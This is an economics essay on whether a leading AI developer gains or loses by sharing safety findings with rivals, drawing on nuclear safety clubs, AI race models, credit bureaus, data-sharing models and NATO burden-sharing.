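The argument holds only if d is positive, meaning that one firm's sharing raises demand for the other's product. If d is negative, the only outcome in which both firms act alike is that neither shares anything. Gal-Or and Ghose also assume that the first bit of sharing benefits the rival enough to outweigh the leaks and that the last bit doesn't. Partial sharing follows almost directly from this assumption, so the model is more an explanation of what sharing does than evidence that firms will share.

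Their evidence for a positive d is slight. They cite a 2002 report in which IT executives worried more about the effect of security breaches on consumer confidence than about the direct losses. This suggests that confidence is worth protecting, but it doesn't show that a sharing club increases it. A club can do that only if customers know it exists and believe it works. A corporate buyer might ask an AI developer about such memberships, but most people who use a chatbot have never heard of them.

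The incentive to share also depends on the kind of finding. It weakens when Gal-Or and Ghose let shared knowledge reduce the rival's cost on every unit it sells, because a rival with lower costs can cut its prices. If the effect is large enough, one firm shares less when the other shares more, and the free riding of the 2003 model returns. A leader might willingly tell a rival about an attack that frightens everyone's customers but withhold a method that halves the computing needed to screen each request.

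Of Gal-Or and Ghose's results, the one on firm size matters most for an unequal club, but it covers less than its wording suggests. They state that security and sharing increase with firm size, and explain that a larger firm gains more from each improvement because it sells more. In the appendix, they work out how a firm's best level of security changes when its own basic demand rises, and then when its rival's does. They do not compare a large firm with a small competitor. Both changes raise the firm's security, and its own demand has more than twice the effect of its rival's. The firm then shares more because it has more to share.

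The analysis gives a reason why a firm shares more when it or its market is bigger. But it doesn't prove that the larger of two rivals shares more than the smaller, because it doesn't solve for the outcome when the firms differ in size and each has adjusted to the other.

Size here is also measured by sales, so it is closer to a firm's stake than to its findings. A leader is more like a firm that is better than its rival at using shared knowledge, a case Gal-Or and Ghose raise only in their conclusion. Their preliminary work suggests that such a firm may invest less and share less. They add that joining may harm a firm that loses its competitive advantage as a result. Banking gives some reason to take this seriously, since large lenders sometimes withhold information about their borrowers from smaller ones.

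The commercial argument therefore explains well why two similar firms might share more than their rivalry would suggest. A leader far ahead of the rest needs some further reason to help them, because the argument applies only weakly to it.

### When one firm's accident hurts them all

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. The federal government then adopted stricter inspection and safety rules and new standards for training plant staff, as *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* recounts. One company had operated the plant, but every operator had to meet the new requirements, including those with excellent records.

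The operators responded by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and spreads lessons among them. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees (1994) draws on well over a hundred interviews to describe dismal safety before the accident and surprisingly successful self-regulation afterwards, with INPO as a powerful force for change. The title refers to the operators' sense that any one of them could ruin the rest.

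One of INPO's methods shows how the better operators used that sense of shared danger. Each year INPO brings together the chief executives of the nuclear companies and, in a closed session, shows them a ranking of their companies from best to worst. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, this puts strong pressure on the companies at the bottom. The ranking is a kind of shared finding that exposes a weak operator to the people with the most reason to want it to improve, while keeping the embarrassment out of the newspapers.

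Nuclear operators are a useful test because the commercial argument barely applies to them. American electricity companies at the time mostly had regional monopolies, so b₂ was close to zero, and Gal-Or and Ghose's model would predict no sharing. The operators cooperated anyway, which suggests that protection can be a sufficient motive without any gain in sales. But the lack of competition also made cooperation easier, since an operator in one state could teach another how to train its staff without losing customers. AI developers also face a shared danger, but they don't have separate territories, so they could lose customers by helping each other.

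The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives a different account of who made the plants safer. It traces the industry's safety culture to protest movements against plants such as Diablo Canyon in California, whose activists became expert at finding faults, and to the tougher regulation that followed the accident. Both accounts can be right. An accident at one plant harms the other operators largely because regulators and the public will punish them all for it. This suggests that a club like INPO depends on outside pressure, and that an industry without such pressure would have less reason to form a club.

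Rees's account concerns the industry as a whole, so it is better evidence that operators saw a common danger than that the largest or most competent gave more than the others. It does suggest that the value of protection to a leader depends on whether outsiders can tell good firms from bad ones. Suppose a serious accident at a small AI developer costs the leader $1 billion through new restrictions and lost trust, but also brings it $300 million of business from customers who want a safer supplier, for a net loss of $700 million. If customers and lawmakers blamed only the developer responsible, the restrictions might cost the leader $200 million, and with the same new business it would come out $100 million ahead. A leader with a reputation for safety could therefore have less reason to make its rivals safe.

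The leader also leaves out harm to others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats this harm as one of the three parts of the hurdle that racing creates for AI developers, along with impatience and the contest for the prize.

### Nuclear help between rival states

Governments have also helped rivals with nuclear safety, even though they distrust each other more than companies usually do. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how the United States and China began cooperating on science after the political opening of the early 1970s, and soon extended this to nuclear science, nuclear power, and civil nuclear safety and security. China had started later and the United States was ahead in all of these fields, but both countries wanted to work together.

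A leader with little to learn thus chose to help a country far behind it. One likely reason is protection, since stolen nuclear material or a badly run reactor can do harm well beyond one country's borders. Protection was probably not the only reason, because Hecker also describes an American wish to resume the collaboration that the Communist revolution had interrupted in 1949, and a government that wants better relations may offer technical help to get them.

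Worsening relations damaged the arrangement. In 2016 the two countries opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. By 2026 strategic competition had derailed official cooperation on the subject, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit organisation that works on nuclear risks. NTI and two Chinese organisations held an unofficial meeting of experts at the centre in July 2026 to continue the discussion. The danger from stolen material presumably did not shrink as relations worsened, so the protection gained by sharing was still worth having. But the loss from sharing, or at least the political damage from being seen to help a competitor, probably grew until it outweighed that protection.

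The kind of help also matters. Some nuclear weapons have electronic locks that prevent a launch without a code. A rival that learned to build such locks would be less likely to start a war by accident, and its weapons would be no more powerful. Knowledge about running reactors is harder to confine to peaceful uses. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers help with civilian nuclear technology to countries that agree not to build nuclear weapons, and critics worry that this help has spread some of the skills needed to build them. AI safety findings vary in the same way. A warning about one string of text that defeats a model's safeguards gives a rival little beyond added safety, while a better method of making models follow instructions would also improve its product.

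### When help makes a rival less careful

Even a finding that improves only safety can backfire. A developer with better safeguards may release a more dangerous model, just as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Economists call this *risk compensation*. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when it matters.

Their model has two states racing to deploy a powerful technology, but firms face the same choices. Each player has one of three levels of knowledge and some chance of moving up a level in each period. It can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The more capable version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster, in which each player loses 1. If there is no disaster, the winner loses nothing and the loser loses e, a number between 0 and 1 that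 Stafford and colleagues call *enmity*. For a firm, e would measure how bad it is to come second.

In one numerical case, with one player ahead and enmity at 0.3, both players deploy their most capable version whenever the chance of disaster on each attempt is below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the trailing player may be willing to wait. Above 20 per cent, the leader may be willing to wait too, and if the other player catches up, both use the weaker version. A safety improvement that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore lead both players to stop holding back, making a disaster at some point in the race more likely. When the model allows several outcomes, Stafford and colleagues pick the least dangerous, so these are the best cases.

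A simpler example, with invented figures, shows what this does to a leader's protection. Suppose a laggard can release either an older model, which earns it $5 million and has a 2 per cent chance of causing a serious accident, or a newer one, which earns it $14 million and has a 12 per cent chance. An accident would cost the laggard $100 million and the leader $1 billion. The laggard expects to make $3 million from the older model and $2 million from the newer, so it releases the older one. Suppose the leader then shares a finding that makes the newer model safer.

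| Laggard and finding | Chance of accident before | Chance of accident after | Leader's protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious laggard, risk of newer model falls to 8% | 2% (older model) | 8% (newer model) | −$60 million |
| Cautious laggard, risk of newer model falls to 1% | 2% (older model) | 1% (newer model) | $10 million |
| Desperate laggard, risk of newer model falls to 8% | 12% (newer model) | 8% (newer model) | $40 million |

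The desperate laggard expects $20 million from the newer model, perhaps because its investors would otherwise leave, so it was going to release that model anyway, and the leader gains by helping it. If the laggard is cautious, the same modest finding leads it to take a risk it had been avoiding, and the leader would have been better off not sharing it.

Stafford and colleagues give researchers similar advice. When rivals are already deploying the most dangerous versions they can build, sharing safety work reduces the danger. When rivals are holding back, it can be better to wait until the research removes most of the risk, or to focus on making a weaker version safe so that rivals choose it instead. This advice is hard to follow because a developer would have to know why a competitor had delayed a product, and can't wait for a complete solution when criminals are already exploiting a flaw.

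There is still little evidence about how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which advanced them 1 step, or unsafe development, which advanced them 1.5. Unsafe choices paid more immediately but increased the player's own risk of a setback, up to a ceiling of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The experiment found no significant difference in how often the 60 and 90 per cent groups chose the unsafe option, although the 90 per cent group should have chosen it less often if people adjust their caution closely to the danger.

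This is weak evidence against risk compensation, because the players were not running companies, the setbacks were private, and the experiment compared two large dangers. Other results from the experiment fit the worry about racing better. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and being behind made them more willing to take risks. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analyses after the data did not support their planned hypotheses, and the effect of position was significant in only one of their two fullest statistical models.

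### Letting a laggard catch up

A leader may worry more about a competent rival than a careless one, because safety findings that help a laggard catch up could turn an easy lead into a close race. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, whether that raises the danger depends on the product of enmity and how well the laggard's current technology works. When the product is high, the laggard already has the motive and the means to take risks. Catching up then makes the race safer, because the laggard can achieve the same performance with technology it understands better. When the product is moderate, the laggard would have waited, and catching up brings it into the race. When the product is very low, neither player deploys anything until the technology is safe.

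The leader's interest in safety therefore conflicts with its commercial interest. The rival most worth helping is a capable one that would be ruined by coming second, which is also the one most likely to take the leader's customers. A weak firm that has nearly given up is a safer competitor if nobody helps it.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms will hold back without any agreement. In their model, safety improves at a fixed rate, and if the more advanced firm's capability gets ahead of it, both firms face a risk of disaster that grows with the gap. When the danger, the pace of safety progress and the firms' running profits are all low, racing is the only stable outcome. When they are high, only holding back is stable, and in between either can happen. A safety finding that makes a given excess of capability less dangerous could thus weaken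 the reason to hold back, while one that speeds up safety progress could strengthen it.

Fudenberg and Koh also show that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities for a time. This gives a leader a reason to tell rivals when it discovers that its own unreleased model can do something dangerous. A rival that knows how capable the leader's models are has less reason to race against an imagined lead, though telling it doesn't directly make any product safer. But the rival could also learn that the leader is further ahead than it thought, and if it is desperate, it may cut corners to catch up.

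A leader could ask for restraint in exchange for help. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, modelled a bargain like the one behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. Paying the laggard to stay out of the race tends to fail. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop once it is too far ahead for the laggard to threaten it, and a laggard that foresees this won't agree. If the leader pays everything at the start, the laggard can take the money and resume the race. Sharing discoveries avoids both problems because it keeps the laggard close enough to return to the race if the leader stops sharing.

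The bargain can work even when neither side can observe the other perfectly, but it depends on how far apart they are. When there is little to gain from small advances in AI, the leader can persuade a laggard to stay out if the laggard is far enough behind. When small advances are valuable and the prize for winning is also large, the laggard must be close enough to force the leader to make a deal. A single leader could therefore have good reason to bargain with its nearest rival but not with the others.

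Companies would find such a pact harder to make than governments would. An agreement in which one competitor promises not to develop a product closely resembles the restraint of trade that competition law exists to prevent, and Gal-Or and Ghose argue that sharing alliances should have no power to restrict output or otherwise limit competition. A leader can warn its rivals about a flaw without asking for anything in return. But if the warning is likely to make them bolder, the leader could protect itself only by requiring such a promise, which may be unlawful.

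## The view that the leader loses by sharing with rivals

A finding can be worth money to the leader just because nobody else has it. Suppose the leading developer knows how to stop its model from helping with dangerous requests without making it refuse harmless ones. It can sell to hospitals and banks that consider rival models too risky or too awkward to use. Once the rivals learn the method, they can compete for those customers, and the leader has to cut its prices or lose some of its business. Economists use the term *informational rent* for the extra profit a firm earns from knowing something its competitors don't.

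This rent is part of the loss from sharing in the rule for the leader's decision, and on the third view it outweighs everything the leader gets back. The leader has the most private knowledge, so it has the most rent to lose, while rivals with few findings have little to offer in return. Such a leader might never join a club, or might leave once its losses from membership grew too large. It could also stay and share only findings that rivals can't use to compete, which would be harder for outsiders to notice.

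The best evidence for this view comes from lending. A bank that has lent to a shop for ten years knows whether the owner pays on time, which competing banks would also like to know. In many countries lenders pool such records through *credit bureaus*, which compile a file on each borrower and sell reports to lenders. The files show who shared what and when, so economists can study the same kind of decisions about sharing that AI developers make in private.

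### Better information against more competition

*Role and Effects of Credit Information Sharing* (Jappelli and Pagano, 2005) summarises the standard model of this choice, which Marco Pagano and Tullio Jappelli published in 1993. Each bank in the model can tell which local applicants are likely to repay, but knows nothing about people who have moved from elsewhere. Some of those newcomers are bad risks whom their old bank would have recognised. If the banks exchange records, each can lend to newcomers as safely as to its existing customers. But each bank's rivals can then also identify its best customers and tempt them away with lower rates.

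Suppose a bank earns an extra $100 a year from each of 1,000 reliable customers because no competitor knows they are reliable. Sharing its information would end this rent of $100,000 but save the bank $300 in bad loans for each newcomer who applies. The bank would not share if it had 200 newcomers a year, because it would save only $60,000, but it would share if it had 400 and could save $120,000.

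Lenders should therefore share more where people move house often. In *Information Sharing in Credit Markets*, an earlier version of the work, Jappelli and Pagano (1991) found widespread sharing in Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, where households were mobile, and very little in Belgium and Italy, where they weren't. This pattern fits the prediction, although these countries also differ in many other ways that affect lending.

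The model concerns banks that decide together whether to share, but banks of different sizes may not benefit equally. If one bank has 900 of a town's borrowers and another has 100, sharing files exposes 900 of the large bank's customers to competition in return for information about 100 people. The small bank exposes 100 customers and learns about 900, so sharing could benefit it while hurting the large bank.

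Even so, lenders have some reason to share their records with rivals. A borrower who takes loans from several lenders at once may end up with more debt than he can repay, and a bank that reports its loans can stop competitors from lending too much to its customers. Because every lender would like to read the others' files while hiding its own, bureaus usually threaten to fine or expel members who withhold data. In United States consumer credit, however, lenders can buy reports without contributing any records, which makes that market useful for studying what they do when withholding carries no penalty.

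### Why American card companies stopped sharing payments

In 2013 the American credit reporting agencies launched Trended Data, a product that distinguished between two kinds of cardholder who had previously looked alike. Two people might each have a $2,000 balance on their statements, but one carries the debt from month to month and pays interest on it, while the other spends that much every month and pays it all off. The second cardholder's company earns a fee from the shops whenever he uses the card. A competitor that can tell the two apart can send each the offer most likely to win them over. The product depended on data about how much cardholders had actually paid, which card companies reported voluntarily.

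*Unraveling Information Sharing in Consumer Credit Markets* (Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad, 2025) uses a random tenth of the consumer files at the credit agency TransUnion from 2009 to 2022. Between 2013 and 2022, the proportion of card accounts with payment data fell by 53 percentage points. None of the six largest card companies shares this data or plans to do so voluntarily. Over the same period, lenders shared more payment data on car loans, mortgages and unsecured loans, so a general worry about privacy or paperwork can't easily explain the fall in card data.

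Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad give three reasons to think that card companies were protecting their customers from competitors. First, payment data improved predictions of the fees a card would earn from shops, after rewards, by 31 per cent, but did little to predict profits on car loans. Second, the companies that stopped sharing had more to protect than those that continued. Their income from interest and other charges, after bad debts, was 36 per cent higher, and their customers spent 31 per cent more on average. Third, the new product led people to switch. It revealed most about the habits of cardholders whose balances were mostly with companies that shared, and these cardholders opened relatively more new cards after the launch.

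This is strong evidence that firms withhold information when it begins to help competitors, though Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad infer the companies' motives from their behaviour. It is weaker evidence about size. The six largest companies all withhold the data, but companies that stopped sharing are compared with companies that continued by how profitable their customers were. A small company with very profitable customers would have had the same reason to stop.

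The card companies stayed in the system and could still buy reports on other lenders' customers. American rules and the industry's own terms require any lender that reports to include balances, late payments and credit limits. The companies kept reporting those and dropped the one item that had become useful to competitors.

Reporting credit limits was once optional too, until the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, made lenders do it. Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad found that cardholders whose limits showed they were low risks then took out new cards with other companies. A rule can therefore make firms share information they would rather withhold, but those firms do lose business.

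Lenders had reported payments for years before 2013, when the agencies found a new use for them. Similarly, a developer in an AI club might share detailed test results for years without harm, until a rival works out how to infer training methods from them. The developer's past sharing would then be a poor guide to whether it keeps sharing.

### Countries with a few big banks

If large banks lose the most from sharing, bureaus should be rarer where a few banks dominate. Bruhn, Farazi and Kanz compared countries in *Bank competition, concentration, and credit reporting* and found that a bureau was significantly less likely to exist where banking was concentrated. It was also less likely where new banks could enter easily, presumably because existing banks feared that newcomers would use the records to take their customers.

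Some countries have a public credit registry, usually run by the central bank, which provides a check on this comparison. Lenders must report to it, so their reluctance to share should make no difference, and Bruhn and colleagues found no significant relationship between concentration or competition and the existence of a registry. The World Bank's *Credit Reporting under the Shadow of Big Banks*, a blog post by two of the three researchers, attributes the main result to very large banks, which would lose more by sharing their extensive records with smaller banks.

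The result is a correlation across countries, so other explanations are possible. Concentrated banking may be more common in small economies, where a bureau would have too few customers to cover its costs. The lack of a bureau could also keep banking concentrated, because newcomers would have no records to rely on.

### Who joined PayNet, and when

Before 2001, American lenders that financed trucks, copiers and farm machinery for small businesses had no shared record of how borrowers had repaid such loans, so they often phoned or faxed competitors to ask. PayNet, a credit bureau founded by former industry executives, offered to provide a shared record. Members had to hand over all their past, present and future contracts, and PayNet expelled those that falsified their records.

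These terms made the data unusually good, because they revealed how each lender had behaved before it joined. In *How Voluntary Information Sharing Systems Form*, Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland (2021) studied 218 lenders that joined between 2001 and 2014, including eight of the ten largest. They divided the market by 23 types of equipment and nine regions, then measured how often borrowers in each part switched lenders. Where few borrowers switch, their existing lenders probably know things about them that outsiders don't.

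Lenders joined earlier when borrowers in their existing markets already switched often, which left them little rent to protect. They also joined earlier when few borrowers switched in the markets they might enter, because they most needed information there. In an earlier version of the research, *Economics of Voluntary Information Sharing*, Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland (2018) found that lenders delayed joining when their existing markets were concentrated among a few firms. All three findings fit Pagano and Jappelli's trade-off.

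The results on size give less support to the third view. The early members were large lenders with business spread over many markets, while small, specialised lenders joined late. Large lenders relied on statistical models, which more data would improve. Specialists relied on their own expertise and on information they had collected themselves, so they gave up more by sharing their files. The biggest firms in this market did not have the most valuable private knowledge. If the same is true of AI, the developer most reluctant to share might be a small laboratory with one excellent testing method.

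Both small and large lenders gained something from joining PayNet. Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland (2016), in *Information Sharing and Lender Specialization*, compared lenders' business in the year before and the year after they joined. Small lenders expanded into 16.0 per cent more states and 17.5 per cent more industries. The increases for large lenders, 2.7 and 3.4 per cent, were too small to distinguish from no change. But large lenders raised the proportion of small firms among their clients by more than a third, probably because PayNet's credit scores helped them assess businesses they had found hard to judge.

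A lender might have joined because it was about to expand anyway, so the 2018 version looked at what existing members did when another lender joined. If a lender with many farm-equipment contracts joined in 2006, a lender already in the bureau could use those records in 2007, but one that joined in 2008 could not. A large increase (one standard deviation) in the records for one type of equipment in one region typically led members to lend 7.4 per cent more in that market, while non-members' lending didn't change. The records themselves therefore probably caused the expansion, but all three versions use data from the same bureau, so they can't confirm one another as separate studies could.

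### Joining because staying out is worse

PayNet also hurt lenders that stayed out. As membership grew, borrowers switched lenders more often, and non-members lost customers and market share. The quality of their remaining loans also fell. Many borrowers deal with several lenders, so members could presumably recognise a non-member's best customers from those customers' contracts with other lenders.

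These losses eventually led many non-members to join. Liberti and colleagues found that lenders joined sooner when more of their competitors in existing markets had already joined, especially if their own borrowers were switching lenders often. Citibank compared the bureau to a network of cash machines, in which a bank must open its machines to other banks' customers if it wants its own customers to be able to use those banks' machines.

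A leader can therefore join a club even though it would earn more if the club did not exist. Suppose it earns 100 with no club, 80 if its rivals form one without it, and 90 if it joins them. Once its rivals have formed a club, the leader gains 10 by joining, though it still earns 10 less than if nobody shared. This qualifies the third view, since a leader that loses from a club's existence may still be one of its most active members.

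The pressure works only if the rivals can harm the leader by sharing among themselves. PayNet's other members together held much information that any single lender lacked. If one AI developer has 80 of the 100 findings in an industry, a club of the rest can offer customers little that the leader can't. The leader is also under no pressure to share if it can receive findings without sending any, as the card companies could. PayNet made its members share everything, so lenders that wanted its records had to accept the competition that came with them.

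### How a rival's gain becomes the leader's loss

Lending shows that firms protect private knowledge, but not how unequal they must be before sharing hurts the leader. *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2023) works this out for two firms that use data to improve their products. Its example is a city with a few taxi companies, each training a machine-learning model on its own trips to schedule drivers. A better model lowers the cost of each ride. If two of the companies pool their data, both cut their costs, but the one that started with less data improves more.

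The cost of producing one unit with n pieces of data is

c = a + b/n<sup>β</sup>.

Here a is the cost with a perfect model, and b measures how much is left to gain from data. The exponent β, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly more data helps, and a low β means a harder task that goes on rewarding extra data for longer. A further number, γ, measures how similar the two products are. It is 0 if they don't compete at all and approaches 1 as they become interchangeable. If each firm chooses how much to produce, firm i's profit against firm j is

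[(2 − γ − 2c<sub>i</sub> + γc<sub>j</sub>) / ((2 − γ)(2 + γ))]<sup>2</sup>.

The firm thus gains from a reduction in its own cost, with a weight of 2, and loses from an equal reduction in its rival's cost, with a weight of γ.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a is 0.2, b is 4, β is 1 and γ is 0.5. The leader has 80 units of data and its rival has 20, so their costs are 0.25 and 0.40. If they pool everything, both have 100 units and a cost of 0.24. Pooling lowers the leader's cost by only 0.01, which counts 0.02 in its favour, but lowers its rival's by 0.16, which counts 0.08 against the leader. The table gives the resulting profits, multiplied by 1,000.

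| | Leader's profit | Rival's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 102.4 | 48.4 | 150.8 |
| Full sharing | 92.4 | 92.4 | 184.8 |
| Bargain over partial sharing | 104.0 | 52.9 | 156.9 |

Full sharing nearly doubles the rival's profit and reduces the leader's by about a tenth. Their combined profit rises, so the rival could afford to pay the leader for its data. The leader refuses to share without such a payment.

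Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that when products compete, a firm gains from full sharing only if its rival holds more than a threshold proportion of the combined data. With the numbers above, the threshold is one-third. It rises to about 40 per cent if the products are nearly identical (γ of 0.9) and falls to about 18 per cent if they barely compete (γ of 0.1). A harder task lowers it slightly, to about 31 per cent when β is 0.5, because the leader can still benefit from the rival's data.

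Closer competitors therefore share less in this model, where the data help a rival undercut the firm that shared them, and more in Gal-Or and Ghose's, where a shared finding brings the rival new demand. The same developer could face both situations. Sharing a technique that makes a rival's product cheaper to run is closer to the first, and sharing a warning that prevents a scandal at a rival is closer to the second.

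In the last row of the table, the firms can share part of their data. Tsoy and Konstantinov assume that they settle on the split that maximises the product of their gains, a standard model of bargaining. In the example, the rival gives all 20 of its units and the leader gives about 2.4 of its 80, or 3 per cent. Both are slightly better off than without a deal, but most of the benefit of full sharing is lost.

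This is close to the reverse of the exploitation of the great by the small, because the small firm shares all its data and the large one shares almost none. The imbalance grows quickly as the firms' holdings become more unequal. When they are very unequal and β is 1, the fraction of its data that the leader shares is roughly proportional to the cube of the ratio of the rival's data to the leader's, so halving that ratio cuts the fraction to about an eighth. To an outsider, the leader would look like a member that had joined but contributed only a token amount.

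The model leaves out the harm that a rival's accidents can do to the leader, and Tsoy and Konstantinov note that it also ignores the reputational damage to a firm that refuses to share. The model treats all data as alike, which suits taxi trips better than safety findings. The leader's hundredth record of a trip across town adds little, but a rival's only safety finding might be a serious flaw that the leader had missed.

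### Sharing by formula

A leader can sometimes gain more from sharing than a token bargain offers. Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, studied firms that compete mainly on the quality of their predictions and little on price, such as search engines and recommendation sites. Customers are more likely to visit the firm with the better predictions, and more likely to buy once there. They prove that there is always a way to divide the data that makes every firm better off.

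Their method gives each firm just enough data to improve its predictions by the same percentage. Suppose 50 per cent of the leader's visitors buy and 40 per cent of its rival's do. With all the data, either firm could reach 52 per cent. If both receive everything, the leader loses its advantage, and in the simplest version of the model its profit falls by about 6 per cent. A central pool can instead give the leader everything and the rival only enough to reach 41.6 per cent. Both then improve by 4 per cent, neither takes customers from the other, and each firm's profit rises by 4 per cent.

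Colin-Mourre and colleagues tested the method on hotel searches from the travel site Expedia, dividing 20,000 records among two to ten imaginary firms. Profits rose by between 8 and 68 per cent. The gain was smallest when there were only two firms, the prediction task was easy and the data was split as unequally as in any of their tests. Even then, the larger firm had only about 62 per cent of the data, so the test does not show how much a more dominant leader would gain. They acknowledge that the benefits in more unequal markets need further study.

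Firms might also cheat by hiding some of their data from the pool. In the Expedia test, this raised a firm's profit by at most 0.04 per cent when it cheated alone and 1.4 per cent when two firms cheated at once. A leader would therefore have little reason to hide data, as long as it trusted the pool to give its rivals no more than the formula allowed.

Such a formula would be hard to apply to safety findings. A pool can give a small firm 3,000 hotel records instead of 10,000, but part of a warning would be of little use to a developer. The pool could withhold some findings entirely, but smaller developers would then remain exposed to flaws the club already knew how to fix. The formula protects the leader's market position by limiting how much its rivals improve, which defeats much of the purpose of a safety club.

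### Do data-rich firms ever have a reason to share?

Jens Prüfer of Tilburg University and Paul de Bijl of the Dutch competition authority state the third view most strongly. Their article on data-driven markets, *From Tipping to Trustees* (PYMNTS, 2026), argues that voluntary pools fail because data-rich firms earn monopoly profits by hoarding their data and have no incentive to share anything of real value. According to a trade-press account of the article, PYMNTS's *Economists Say Voluntary Data Sharing Won't Save Competition*, they expect such pools to attract firms with little data, along with a few data-rich firms that join in name only and submit poor or outdated records.

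According to this argument, a small lead grows because a firm with more customers learns more from their behaviour, so it can improve its product more cheaply and copy whatever a rival invents. The rival foresees this and stops investing. Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, modelled two firms that repeatedly choose how much to spend on innovation. They found that such markets move towards monopoly under very mild conditions, after which neither firm has much reason to innovate. A leader that shares its data therefore gives up its profit this year and the prospect of having the market to itself.

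Prüfer and de Bijl conclude that sharing needs a legal duty with real penalties. They would apply it to financial firms with more than 30 per cent of a market. One public body would set the rules, and another would run the shared data and check its quality. They are also sceptical of formulas for dividing a pool fairly. The value of data changes with time and with what it is combined with, so members will dispute any calculation, and whoever settles the disputes may have interests of their own.

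Their claim that data-rich firms have *no* reason to share is too strong. Large lenders were among the first to join PayNet, and they had to share all their data with it. *Softening Competition Through Unilateral Sharing of Customer Data* also describes a case in which a data-rich firm gains by giving data for free to a competitor that has less. The firm shares information about some of the customers who lean towards the competitor but withholds information about the most loyal of them. The competitor then charges those loyal customers more, which makes it a less aggressive rival and leaves customers as a group worse off.

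A firm may also share data to make a powerful rival depend on it. In *The Strategic Value of Data Sharing in Interdependent Markets*, a larger company is moving into a specialist firm's market. If the specialist shares its data, the newcomer needs to invest less in its own product and has an interest in the specialist's survival. A small laboratory might supply a large developer with test results for the same reason. Both cases are theoretical, but they show that a firm with valuable data can gain by sharing it even with a competitor.

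### A borrower's record and a safety finding

All of this evidence concerns information that helps a firm win customers or serve them more cheaply. A competitor can use a credit record to approach a particular person with a better offer, but it cannot use a string of text that defeats a model's safeguards to identify a customer. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's model, the leader loses only because its data lower the rival's costs, so it would lose nothing by sharing a warning that left those costs unchanged. Lenders' behaviour is therefore a better guide to how developers treat commercially useful findings than to how they treat simple warnings.

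However, some safety findings are commercially useful. A method that reduces dangerous answers without increasing needless refusals makes a better product. Even a plain warning can help a rival pass a bank's security review and compete for a contract that the leader would otherwise win. The more customers choose an AI model for its safety, the more sharing a finding resembles a lender sharing a borrower's record with its rivals.

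Lenders also have less reason than AI developers to worry about a competitor's mistakes. A bank that turns away a bad borrower may be happy to see him go to a rival, but a serious accident at one AI developer could bring new restrictions on all of them. This is a reason to expect AI developers to share safety findings more than lenders share credit records.

But withholding is easier to hide in AI. Loan contracts have standard fields, and PayNet drew them directly from its members' computers and tested whether they were complete. Nobody can test findings this way, because a club doesn't know what its members have discovered. The developer with the string of text could share it with its rivals but withhold the search method that produced it, much as the card companies kept reporting late payments after they stopped reporting what their customers paid. The rivals could block that attack, but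 they would have to find the next one themselves.

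## Whether small members give less than their share when this is measured

Governments publish their defence budgets, so contributions to a military alliance are much easier to see than contributions to a club of AI developers. Olson and Zeckhauser found that in 1964, NATO's larger economies spent larger shares of their income on defence. The figures for most of the following decades don't show this pattern, which suggests that the largest member of an alliance doesn't generally contribute more than its share.

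### NATO after 1966

Sandler and Murdoch (2000), in *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond*, repeated the 1964 test for every year from 1988 to 1999. They ranked the allies by national income and by the share of it spent on the military. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.31 in 1988, 0.05 in 1996 and 0.12 in 1999. With only fifteen to eighteen countries, the correlation would have to reach roughly 0.45 or 0.5, depending on the version of the test, to be statistically significant. The earlier studies they reviewed broadly agree that larger allies spent disproportionately more until about 1967, and that the correlation was rarely significant after that, with 1973 the main exception.

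In their explanation, NATO relied until 1967 mostly on the threat of American nuclear retaliation, which can protect fifteen countries as easily as two. It then adopted flexible response, a doctrine of answering an attack with a measured amount of force, which required tanks and soldiers as well as missiles. An ally that neglected its own forces might now invite an attack. Some spending, such as Britain's on its forces in Northern Ireland and the Falklands, also helped only the country that paid for it. Economists call this the *joint product* model, because one defence budget buys several goods, some shared and some private. A country can leave less to a larger ally when it can get more of its protection only by paying for it.

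If this is right, each ally's share of NATO's total spending should roughly match its share of the benefits. Sandler and Murdoch estimated each ally's share of the benefits by averaging its shares of NATO's income, NATO's population, and NATO's coastlines and borders with non-members. In 1990 the Netherlands paid 1.47 per cent of the total and received an estimated 1.54 per cent of the benefits, while France paid 8.45 per cent and received an estimated 6.39 per cent. They found no systematic difference between the two shares in any year of the 1990s.

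This is weaker support than it sounds. Nobody knows how much a government values its coastline relative to its population, so the equal weights are a guess, as Sandler and Murdoch acknowledge. With so few countries, the test could also miss a real mismatch between payments and benefits. And because it ranks the gaps between them, doubling the largest overpayment would not change the result.

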